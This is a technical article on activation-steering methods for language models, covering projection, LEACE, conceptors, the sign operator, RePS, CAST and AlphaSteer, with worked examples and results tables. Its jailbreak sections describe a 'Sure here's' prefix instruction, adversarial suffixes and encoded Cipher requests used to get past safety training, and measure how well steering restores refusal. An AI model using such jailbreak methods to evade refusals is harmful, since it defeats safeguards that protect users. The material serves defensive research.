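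Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on refusal in ten open models. Compared with addition, it made a model's behaviour depend more on α and less on the prompt. The control was imperfect, and values of α slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked best. In a recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, plain projection produced a string of digits and word fragments, while the affine edit left the model fluent. The researchers inspected the activations and found that projection was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. This is only one model, and plain projection works without such a collapse in many transformers, so the reference amount probably matters most where ordinary activations lie far from zero along r.

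Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far zero is from neutral using pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers. On their scale, a single neuron's value on the original prompt counts as +1, its value on the partner prompt as −1, and the midpoint as 0. Where an activation of zero falls on this scale depends on the data.

The same arithmetic works for components along v. A and B have components 3 and −1, so their midpoint is 1. Projection puts A at −0.5 on the scale, past neutral and halfway to B's value, and B at +0.5. For a pair with components 5 and 3, the midpoint is 4, and projection puts the first activation at −4 and the second at +4. Removing the component therefore makes the second activation's signal four times stronger.

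### Hiding a concept from every linear classifier

Concept erasure aims to change activations so that no classifier of a given type can detect a concept, which is a stronger goal than zeroing the component along one vector. Most work deals with linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of an activation's entries and add a constant. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say that activations "linearly guard" a concept if no linear classifier predicts it with a lower average loss than a classifier that always gives the same answer. Loss is the penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions, and their definition covers every convex loss, including the standard ones.

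They proved that this condition holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. If the class means are equal, the average outputs are too. Under a convex loss, varying the outputs around that average can't reduce the expected loss.

Of the four prompts that produced v, the honest ones gave (4, 1) and (2, 5), and the dishonest ones gave (1, 2) and (−1, 4). Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, 5) for the honest prompts and (0, 2) and (0, 4) for the dishonest ones. Both pairs average (0, 3), so a linear classifier trained in the usual way assigns every prompt a 50 percent probability of being honest. But the honest activations both lie 2 units from the average and the dishonest ones lie 1 unit from it, so a nonlinear classifier using this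 distance separates them perfectly. Even a linear cut-off at 4.5 on the second coordinate sorts three of the four correctly, which the theorem allows because it limits the loss, not the number of correct answers.

For a concept with two classes, projecting out the difference between the class means is always enough, but projecting out another vector may not be. For example, the first pair of prompts alone gives the vector (3, −1). Projecting it out shrinks the difference between the means from (3, 0) to (0.3, 0.9), about a third of its original length, and a linear classifier can still use what remains. A concept with k classes, where k is more than two, can require projecting out as many as k − 1 directions. Part of speech is one such concept.

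Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove the leftovers by repetition. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and projects out the direction that the classifier uses. It then trains a new classifier on the result, and continues until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class. They applied INLP to gender in word vectors:

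| Edit | Accuracy of a linear classifier at predicting gender |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man" | 80.7% |
| Ten rounds of INLP | 54.4% |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 49.3% |

After all 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy.

Repeated projection also removes much besides the concept. Belrose and colleagues report that 20 rounds of INLP on part of speech removed 360 dimensions from the activations of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and still did not erase the concept completely, while their own method erased it by removing 17. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that mean projection, a single projection along the difference between class means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as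 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

Mean projection is still not the smallest edit that works. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that makes the class means equal with the least average squared change. Let d be the difference between two class means, μ the mean of all activations, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the LEACE formula for two classes simplifies to

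h' = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

Like plain projection, LEACE moves each activation along d. It differs in how far it moves it. It measures from the overall mean instead of from zero, and Σ⁻¹ adjusts for correlations between the component along d and everything else. Here are the results for the four prompts, with a simple affine edit for comparison:

| | Before | Plain projection | Projection with reference 1.5 | LEACE |
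|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (2.7, 1) |
| Honest | (2, 5) | (0, 5) | (1.5, 5) | (0.3, 5) |
| Dishonest | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.5, 2) | (2.1, 2) |
| Dishonest | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) | (1.5, 4) | (0.9, 4) |
| Average squared change | | 5.5 | 3.25 | 2.35 |

All three edits give the honest and dishonest prompts the same mean. Across the four prompts, the first number tends to fall by 0.6 for each unit the second rises. LEACE keeps this part of the first number, which a linear classifier could predict from the second number anyway, and removes the rest. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain projection is identical to LEACE when activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction, and no correlations between directions.

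A smaller edit does not necessarily steer better. When Marshall and colleagues tried LEACE for refusal, their control over the model did not improve and often got worse.

The guarantee of "perfect linear concept erasure" is also limited. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it holds on the data used to fit the edit, but not automatically on new data. It also applies to the data as a whole, not necessarily to each group within it. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted that gender can be undetectable across a full set of biographies but still detectable among those of nurses.

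He and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. They study medical-image embeddings, the vectors a model computes from scans. Suppose patients with a certain diagnosis are more likely to have a chest tube. If the vectors still carry a linear signal for the diagnosis, that signal alone makes the average vector differ between patients with and without tubes. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so an opposite difference must exist among patients who share a diagnosis. In chest X-rays, they could still detect tubes within diagnosis groups after applying LEACE. For the same reason, an edit that hides honesty across all prompts combined could leave it readable within one topic.

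### Sufficient for a behaviour, or necessary for it

Adding a direction where a behaviour would not normally occur tests whether the direction is sufficient for that behaviour, while projecting it out where the behaviour normally would occur tests whether the direction is necessary. Refusal is the best-known behaviour to pass both tests. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction weakened refusal and adding it induced refusal, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the finding.

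Neither test is conclusive. Adding a vector may produce a behaviour even if the model normally produces it another way, and Venkatesh and Kurapath found that many different vectors steer almost equally well. Projecting out a vector v may leave the behaviour unchanged even if the model uses v. This can happen when a high component along either v or some other vector u is enough to produce the behaviour.

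Projection can also stop a behaviour by damaging the model, so the test needs controls. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations with INLP and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. They compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the model back the correct grammatical labels and trained its final stage to use them. If accuracy recovers, the loss of those labels can explain the drop in accuracy.

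A property can be easy to read from the activations without being useful to the model. In one study, a linear classifier could tell where phrases begin with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly raised the model's word prediction accuracy, from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Removing the distinction between nouns, verbs and other coarse parts of speech lowered it to 62 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90 percent.

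Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with other ways of removing the same properties. The figures are BERT's accuracy at predicting words, and each random control removes as many directions as the method above it:

| Edit | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
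|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random control for mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results can't be used to judge whether BERT needs these properties. For grammatical relations, INLP used 779 projections on activations with only 768 entries, and removing a matching number of random directions destroyed nearly everything. Mean projection used 41 projections and LEACE removed 41 directions, and both did more damage than their random controls in all three cases.

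Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 85 percentage points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. A researcher who used only INLP could have concluded that BERT can barely predict a word without grammatical relations. The choice of projection can therefore change the result of the necessity test even when the concept, model and data stay the same.

### Several directions at once, and soft projections

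If a concept occupies several directions, a researcher can remove all of them together. Removing them one at a time does not work unless they are at right angles. Projecting A = (3, 4) along (1, 0) gives (0, 4). Projecting the result along (0.6, 0.8) then gives (−1.92, 1.44), which has a component along (1, 0) again. The correct formula treats the directions as a group:

h' = h − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹Vh

Each row of V is one direction, and VVᵀ accounts for the overlap between them. In this example the two directions cover the whole plane, so the formula gives (0, 0). In an activation space with several thousand dimensions, removing two directions leaves nearly everything else in place.

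Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control refusals that come from a model's safety training. Even five did not reliably control refusals caused by an instruction in the prompt, such as one to decline every request, including harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent. Projecting out more directions removes more of a behaviour, but also more of what the model uses for other purposes.

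A conceptor avoids the all-or-nothing choice. It is a matrix that keeps a fraction of each direction, depending on how far a set of sample activations extends along it. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, calculate it as

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the average of hhᵀ over the samples, I is the identity matrix, and a is a setting called the aperture. The conceptor multiplies an activation's component along each principal direction by s/(s + a⁻²), where s is the samples' average squared component along that direction. This factor is close to 1 when s is large and close to 0 when s is small. A larger aperture brings every factor closer to 1.

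Suppose the samples have average squared components of 9 and 1 along the two axes, and the aperture is 1. The conceptor keeps 9/10 of the first component and 1/2 of the second, so A = (3, 4) becomes (2.7, 2). The matrix I − C softly removes the concept instead, turning A into (0.3, 2). Researchers can also combine two conceptors with a formula that corresponds to logical AND, which keeps what both concepts share.

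Postmus and Abreu used conceptors to make GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, carry out simple tasks on a word, such as giving its opposite. They compared them with adding the average activation from prompts that demonstrate the task. They also tried a centred version of addition, which first subtracts a general average so that the vector contains less of what all prompts have in common. The figures show accuracy with the best layer and settings for each method:

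| Task | Addition | Centred addition | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capital of a country | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |

Conceptors did best on every task, but centring narrowed the gap by between a third and two-thirds. Much of their lead over plain addition therefore reflects a weak steering vector. Postmus and Abreu did not measure how either method affected the model's other abilities.

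In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on sentiment, political leaning and depression. They calculated each conceptor from examples of both ends of each concept's scale. At layers where a concept occupied several dimensions, conceptors matched or beat addition. Conceptors produced degenerate text in 13 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for addition.

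The paper also argues that a conceptor can achieve any effect that addition can, because the directions it keeps include most of the mean-difference vector. This does not follow for a conceptor used on its own, because multiplying a component of −1 by a factor between 0 and 1 leaves it negative, whereas addition can move it to +1. A conceptor built from both ends of a scale preserves the concept and filters out other things, but it does not steer activations toward one end rather than the other.

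### Why the concept can come back

Projection removes the component along v at one layer, but every later layer adds its own output to the residual stream. These layers can reintroduce the concept from information the edit left in place, such as related features, nonlinear traces of the concept, or the activations of unedited tokens.

Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from one layer of BERT, then trained new classifiers on the layers after it. When they made the edit in the first seven layers, the later classifiers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Edits in higher layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points, perhaps because fewer layers remained to restore the information. When the researchers hid the word itself from the model, the pattern reversed, and early edits lowered accuracy more than later ones.

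Removing several directions can be harder for a model to recover from than removing one. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing one concept direction during the second pass left all 42 test answers correct, but removing ten there left only 6 correct. Removing ten random directions left most answers intact. The paper concludes that the next pass can reconstruct what a narrow edit removes. The single-direction test alone would therefore have suggested that the second pass hardly mattered.

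A model's behaviour can also recover without anything rebuilding the concept. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal from these neurons and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the correct answer. Inside the normal range of the signal, the contribution followed a straight line:

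contribution = own part + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal on the scale from +1 to −1, and γ is a fixed number for each neuron or direction. If the own part is 2 and γ is −3, the contribution is −1 when the signal is intact and 2 when it is gone. The neuron works against the correct answer until the signal is removed, so it looks as though the neuron is compensating for the damage. Of the 81 neurons and directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope γ, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The direction removed by a projection may therefore have contributed a lot to a behaviour even if the behaviour drops only slightly.

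To stop later layers from rebuilding a concept, Belrose and colleagues erased it at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last, as Zou and colleagues did with contrast vectors. Using part of speech as the concept, they compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that projects out the relevant directions without adjusting for correlations or adding back a reference. The table shows how badly each model predicts text, in bits per byte, with lower numbers being better:

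| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The random control shows that these models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech, but how heavily they appear to rely on it depends on the edit. With SAL, every model in the table did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least as well as that predictor. With LEACE, the LLaMA models met this standard but the Pythia models did not, so even the smallest linear edit at each layer probably removed more than part-of-speech information from Pythia.

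## What does an edit that depends on the activation's current state do?

Where addition pushes every activation the same way along v, the sign operator, which Zou and colleagues call the piecewise operation, pushes each one further in the direction it already leans:

h' = h + α sign(h·v)v

With v = (1, 0) and α = 2 again, A = (3, 4) has a positive component along v, so the edit adds 2 to it and gives (5, 4). B = (−1, 4) has a negative component, so the edit subtracts 2 and gives (−3, 4).

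| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component along v | 3 | 5 | −1 | −3 |
| Norm | 5 | 6.40 | 4.12 | 5 |
| Cosine with v | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.24 | −0.60 |
| Angle to v | 53° | 39° | 104° | 127° |

The gap along v grows from 4 to 8, and the gap between the cosines grows from 0.84 to 1.38. Addition with the same coefficient left the gap along v at 4 and shrank the cosine gap to 0.54. But the sign operator only moves activations further apart if their components along v have opposite signs. Components of 3 and 1 become 5 and 3, which are still 2 apart.

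If v stands for honesty, the edit makes A more honest and B more dishonest, so it does not help a developer who wants honest answers everywhere. Because the operator strengthens whichever classification the activation already carries, it suits tasks where the right behaviour depends on the input, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Replacing v with −v flips both the sign and the vector, so the edit stays the same and the arbitrary sign of a principal component doesn't matter. A negative α moves activations towards zero and can move them past it. With α = −2, A moves from 3 to 1, and B crosses zero from −1 to 1.

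### Where zero lies

If two activations have components of 0.1 and −0.1 along v, the sign operator changes those components to 2.1 and −2.1, widening the gap between them from 0.2 to 4.2. A small change in a prompt's wording could therefore decide whether an activation is pushed in the positive or negative direction.

The position of zero therefore matters a great deal, and nothing guarantees that zero separates the two groups. The four prompts that produced v illustrate the problem:

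| Prompt | Component before | After, boundary at 0 | After, boundary at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Honest | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dishonest | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Dishonest | −1 | −3 | −3 |

With the boundary at 0, the edit moves one of the dishonest prompts to 3, the honest average. Moving the boundary to 1.5, halfway between the two groups' averages, fixes this. For a unit vector v and a boundary m, the formula becomes h' = h + α sign(h·v − m)v.

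Marshall and colleagues pointed out that ordinary activations often lie far from zero. As a result, they may all have a positive component along the steering direction, in which case the sign is always 1 and the sign operator is just addition.

### The test on jailbreaks

Zou and colleagues tried the operator on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to make it refuse harmful requests more reliably. They built a harmfulness vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The vector classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90 percent accuracy.

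They then added two jailbreaks, which are pieces of text designed to get past a model's safety training. One was a manually written instruction to start the answer with "Sure here's", and the other was an adversarial suffix, a string of near-nonsense found by automated search. Vicuna now complied with many harmful requests, but the vector still classified over 90 percent of instructions correctly. The activations contained the information needed to refuse, and the sign operator offered a way to amplify it.

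The main test used 500 new instructions, half of them harmful:

| Setting | Edit | Harmless requests followed | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | None | 94% | 99% |
| | Addition | 86% | 99% |
| | Sign operator | 88% | 99% |
| Manual jailbreak | None | 98% | 65% |
| | Addition | 95% | 78% |
| | Sign operator | 96% | 84% |
| Adversarial suffix | None | 98% | 16% |
| | Addition | 92% | 81% |
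| | Sign operator | 92% | 83% |

Both edits clearly work against the adversarial suffix, raising refusals from 16 percent to more than 80 percent. The difference between the two is much smaller. On harmless requests, the sign operator leads addition by 2, 1 and 0 points in the three settings, although Zou and colleagues write that addition causes a sharper trade-off and over-rejection of harmless instructions.

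Each percentage comes from about 250 instructions, so a rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/250), or 2.2 points at 86 percent. If the samples are treated as independent, the 2-point difference between addition's 86 percent and the sign operator's 88 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 6 points either way. Addition does over-reject compared with no edit, lowering the rate from 94 percent to 86, but the sign operator lowers it nearly as much.

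The sign operator's best result is on harmful requests under the manual jailbreak, where the model refused 84 percent with the operator and 78 percent with addition. The margin of error is about 7 points, so even this 6-point difference could be chance. Both edits were tested on the same instructions, so comparing them instruction by instruction might be more precise than this calculation. In the published percentages, the sign operator does at least as well as addition in every setting, but the evidence that it is better is weak.

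The vector's mistakes also limit the sign operator. If 25 of the 250 harmful instructions fell on the harmless side of the boundary, the operator would push them further towards harmless, while addition would push them towards harmful along with every other instruction.

### Removing only one side

One-sided removal sets positive components along v to zero, as projection does, but leaves negative ones unchanged. With u for v scaled to length one, the formula is

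h' = h − ReLU(h·u)u

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A has a component of 3, so the edit subtracts it and gives (0, 4). B has a component of −1, so the edit subtracts nothing and B stays at (−1, 4). If v stood for toxicity, this edit would remove toxicity where it was present and leave the activations for polite text unchanged.

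Like the sign operator, one-sided removal follows a different rule on each side of zero. The two rules meet at zero, though, so the edit bends there where the sign operator jumps:

| Component before | Sign operator, α = 2 | One-sided removal | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −2.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Under one-sided removal, two activations that start close together along v stay at least as close. The edit changes activations just on either side of the boundary by almost the same amount, so the boundary's exact position matters less. However, it changes borderline activations very little, even when a larger change is needed.

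ReLU's bend is also easier to train with than the sign function's jump. Gradient descent uses how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. The sign function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so it gives gradient descent no information about which way to move the boundary. ReLU has a slope of 1 on the positive side, so activations there do provide that information.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use one-sided removal for this purpose. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains one vector per concept, such as "terms related to apple trees". For each concept they collect 72 instructions, each with an ordinary response and a response that contains the concept. Training then minimises

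loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Δ⁺ measures how strongly the model prefers the response with the concept when the vector is added. Δ⁻ measures how strongly it prefers the ordinary response under one-sided removal along the same vector. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the loss falls as either preference grows. To score well, a vector therefore has to produce the concept when added and suppress it under removal. Both preferences compare log-probabilities per token and give extra weight to the preferred response if the unedited model assigns it a low probability.

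Wu and colleagues compared RePS with vectors trained only to make the concept responses more probable. A language model graded each output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. For suppression, an output gets a higher concept grade for leaving the concept out.

| Task | Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
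|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a concept | Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| | Standard training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| | RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Suppressing a concept | Prompt | 1.397 | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| | Standard training | 1.211 | 1.154 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| | RePS | 1.205 | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

The figures for the two Gemma 2 models come from layers 10 and 20. On these smaller models, vectors trained with RePS steer better than vectors trained the standard way. On the Gemma 3 models their lead is at most 0.04, while repeated runs of the same set-up differed by up to 0.05. Prompting beats both kinds of vector in seven of the eight comparisons, but the vectors are more robust than prompting when a user tries to override the instructions. In a separate test of 20 rules under such attacks, the RePS vector scored 0.870 on the 12B model,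 compared with 0.427 for a prompt placed before the user's message.

None of these scores measures how well one-sided removal works for steering. To suppress a concept after training, the researchers added the vector with a negative coefficient. With α = −3, this moves A to (0, 4), as one-sided removal does, but it also moves B to (−4, 4).

One-sided removal also probably doesn't explain the gains from training. Wu and colleagues used the RePS loss to train low-rank adapters too, which are small additions to a model's weights. For these they replaced one-sided removal with negative coefficients, and the score on the 2B model still rose from 0.710 to 0.798, about as much as it did for vectors. The preference comparison itself probably accounts for most of the gains.

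A follow-up, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), improved on these scores by training the coefficient together with the vector and adding the result to only four tokens of the prompt. With a preference loss, this method scored 0.803 on the 2B model and 0.905 on the 9B model. On Qwen2.5-32B it scored 1.102, slightly above prompting at 1.060.

### A second vector as the switch

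The sign operator and one-sided removal use the same vector to test the activation and to edit it. The test and the edit can require different vectors. For example, to make a model refuse harmful requests, a developer needs to detect harm and then produce refusal.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, separate the two. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), has a condition vector c for detection and a behaviour vector v for the edit:

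h' = h + f(sim(h, proj(h))) α v

Here proj(h) is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity between that part and h. f returns 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. For some models and layers, the edit instead happens when the similarity is below θ.

Suppose c = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), θ = 0.5 and α = 2. A's similarity is 0.6, so the edit switches on and A becomes (3, 6). B's similarity is 0.24, so B stays at (−1, 4). The edit doesn't change A's component along c, because v is perpendicular to c.

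B's cosine with c is −0.24, but its similarity is positive. An activation makes an angle of 90 degrees or less with its own projection, so the similarity is the absolute value of the cosine. The activation (−3, 4) would score 0.6, the same as A, and would trigger the same edit. In practice the researchers first pass the projection through tanh, which compresses large entries, but an activation and its exact opposite still get equal scores. The condition therefore tests how closely an activation lines up with c in either direction, whereas the sign operator tests which side of zero the activation is on.

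Lee and colleagues built the harmfulness condition from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public dataset. They built the refusal vector from 100 instructions combined with 100 typical openings for refusing or complying. They then searched over layers, thresholds and comparison directions for the combination that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the edit switches on when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for that model and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, so a threshold found for one model can't be reused for another.

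CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, the method adds the refusal vector at every later step of the answer. The researchers tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The figures show the percentage that each model refused:

| Model | Harmful, no edit | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no edit | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
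|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 | 100 | 91 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
| Danube 3 | 46 | 77 | 70 | 1 | 46 | 2 |
| OLMo | 53 | 93 | 86 | 5 | 90 | 6 |
| Zephyr | 36 | 99 | 88 | 0 | 95 | 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19 | 98 | 83 | 1 | 92 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 81 | 3 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 26 | 99 | 83 | 2 | 99 | 3 |

These differences are far too large to be sampling error. Adding the refusal vector everywhere made most of the models useless, because they refused nearly every harmless request. With the condition, refusals of harmless requests stayed within 7 points of the unedited model's rate, but the condition also reduced refusals of harmful prompts by up to 16 points.

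The table also allows a rough estimate of how often the switch fires. If the prompts that trigger it are otherwise typical, the share is

(CAST − no edit) / (always steered − no edit)

This gives 81 percent of harmful prompts and 1.5 percent of harmless ones for Hermes 2 Pro, and 83 percent and 7 percent for Zephyr.

Because conditions are yes-or-no tests, developers can combine them. Lee and colleagues built conditions for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and made models refuse if either of two conditions held. Reversing a comparison makes a model refuse everything except one category, which could keep a health assistant on its subject. This worked better for categories that differ clearly from the rest, such as hate speech, than for categories such as legal opinions. Rules that removed refusal for some categories while adding it for others tended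 to interfere with each other.

### A coefficient that varies smoothly

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do without a threshold. They learn a matrix Δ that turns each activation into its own steering vector:

h' = h + λΔh

The coefficient λ sets the overall strength of the edit. The matrix must make Δh close to zero for harmless prompts, so that their activations stay almost unchanged, and close to a fixed refusal vector r for harmful prompts.

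Sheng and colleagues meet the first demand with a null space, the set of directions at right angles to every activation in a collection. A matrix that acts only on those directions gives zero for every activation in the collection. They collect activations from roughly 14,000 harmless prompts, find a matrix P that keeps only the null-space part of an activation, and require Δ to have the form Δ̃P. They then choose Δ̃ by least squares to bring Δ̃Ph close to r on 2,000 harmful prompts, with a penalty that keeps the matrix small.

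Every harmful prompt has the same target r, so the solution simplifies. Whatever the input, Δh is a multiple of r, and we can write the edit as

h' = h + λ(w·h)r

where w is a fixed vector that the fitting determines. AlphaSteer is therefore addition with a coefficient that depends on the activation. Here w does the job of CAST's condition vector, but it sets the strength of the edit where CAST's vector switches the edit on or off.

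Suppose the harmless activations are (0, 2) and (0, 4), A = (3, 4) is harmful, and r = (0, 2). To give zero on both harmless activations, w must lie along the first axis. To give 1 on A, it must be (1/3, 0), if we ignore the penalty. With λ = 1:

| Activation | w·h | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4), harmless | 0 | (0, 4) |
| (1.5, 4) | 0.5 | (1.5, 5) |
| A = (3, 4), harmful | 1 | (3, 6) |
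| B = (−1, 4) | −0.33 | (−1, 3.33) |

An activation halfway between the two groups gets half the push. The push changes linearly and reaches zero at the harmless group, so B, which lies on the far side of that group, gets a small push away from refusal.

In real models the null space is only approximate. The collection has more harmless prompts than an activation has entries, so probably no direction is at right angles to all of their activations. Sheng and colleagues therefore take the null space to be the 60 percent of directions along which the harmless activations extend least. The result on a harmless prompt is a small vector, and the guarantee doesn't cover harmless prompts unlike those in the collection.

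They tested three models on 100 harmful questions, each disguised by seven kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data. To measure side effects they used XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, and two sets of 100 mathematics problems from the benchmarks MATH and GSM8K. All the figures are percentages:

| Model | Edit | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest answered | MATH correct | GSM8K correct |
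|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48 | 92 | 45 | 81 |
| | r always added | 100 | 4 | 37 | 65 |
| | CAST | 81 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 92 | 91 | 46 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 21 | 97 | 67 | 96 |
| | r always added | 100 | 72 | 2 | 1 |
| | CAST | 67 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97 | 96 | 65 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25 | 82 | 44 | 79 |
| | r always added | 99 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
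| | CAST | 73 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98 | 79 | 43 | 79 |

With AlphaSteer, the models refused nearly as many jailbreaks as with constant addition, and their mathematics scores stayed within 3 points of the unedited models', a difference smaller than the sampling error for 100 problems. Its weakest result was on Llama 3.1 against Cipher, an attack that encodes the request. The model refused 63 percent of those requests with AlphaSteer and all of them when r was added everywhere. Encoded requests may produce activations similar to those of harmless requests, which would make w·h small and the edit weak.

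### What a wrong trigger costs

CAST left harmless requests almost untouched in its original paper's test, but here it scored zero on mathematics in all three models. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the trigger misclassifying the problems as malicious prompts. That is plausible, since the original recipe for the harmfulness condition takes its harmless examples from Alpaca's general instructions, and math problems resemble neither these nor the harmful examples. AlphaSteer had an advantage here because its harmless data included 900 problems from the MATH training set.

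A bad trigger can't be the whole explanation for CAST's lower score, though. If CAST used the same refusal vector and coefficient as constant addition, then even a trigger that fired every time would only lower its score to that of constant addition. Llama 3.1 still solved 65 percent of the GSM8K problems under constant addition. CAST's refusal edit must therefore also have been more damaging than constant addition's, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the switch.

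Steering towards an unrelated subject can damage a model's mathematics just as badly. Bao and colleagues added vectors for particular subjects while models solved a short version of GSM8K. With vectors trained on a preference loss and added at every token, accuracy fell from 93 to 4 percent for Gemma 2 9B and from 97 to 7 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. When they steered only four prompt tokens, using vectors trained for that purpose, the models still solved 67 and 79 percent of the problems, respectively. A false alarm in CAST affects the whole answer, so confining the edit to a few tokens could make false alarms much less damaging.

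Even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. At the rates estimated for Hermes 2 Pro, if 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the trigger would catch 81 of them but also fire on about 150 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Nearly two-thirds of the edits would then be made on harmless requests. The thresholds in the published test came from a search on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so a developer facing ordinary traffic would probably want a stricter one.

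The severity of a mistake also depends on the operator. When CAST misses a harmful request, the model behaves as it would have without steering. When the sign operator puts a harmful request on the wrong side, it pushes the activation further towards harmless, which could be worse than no edit. Mistakes near the boundary are mildest with one-sided removal, because it removes very little from an activation that barely crosses zero.

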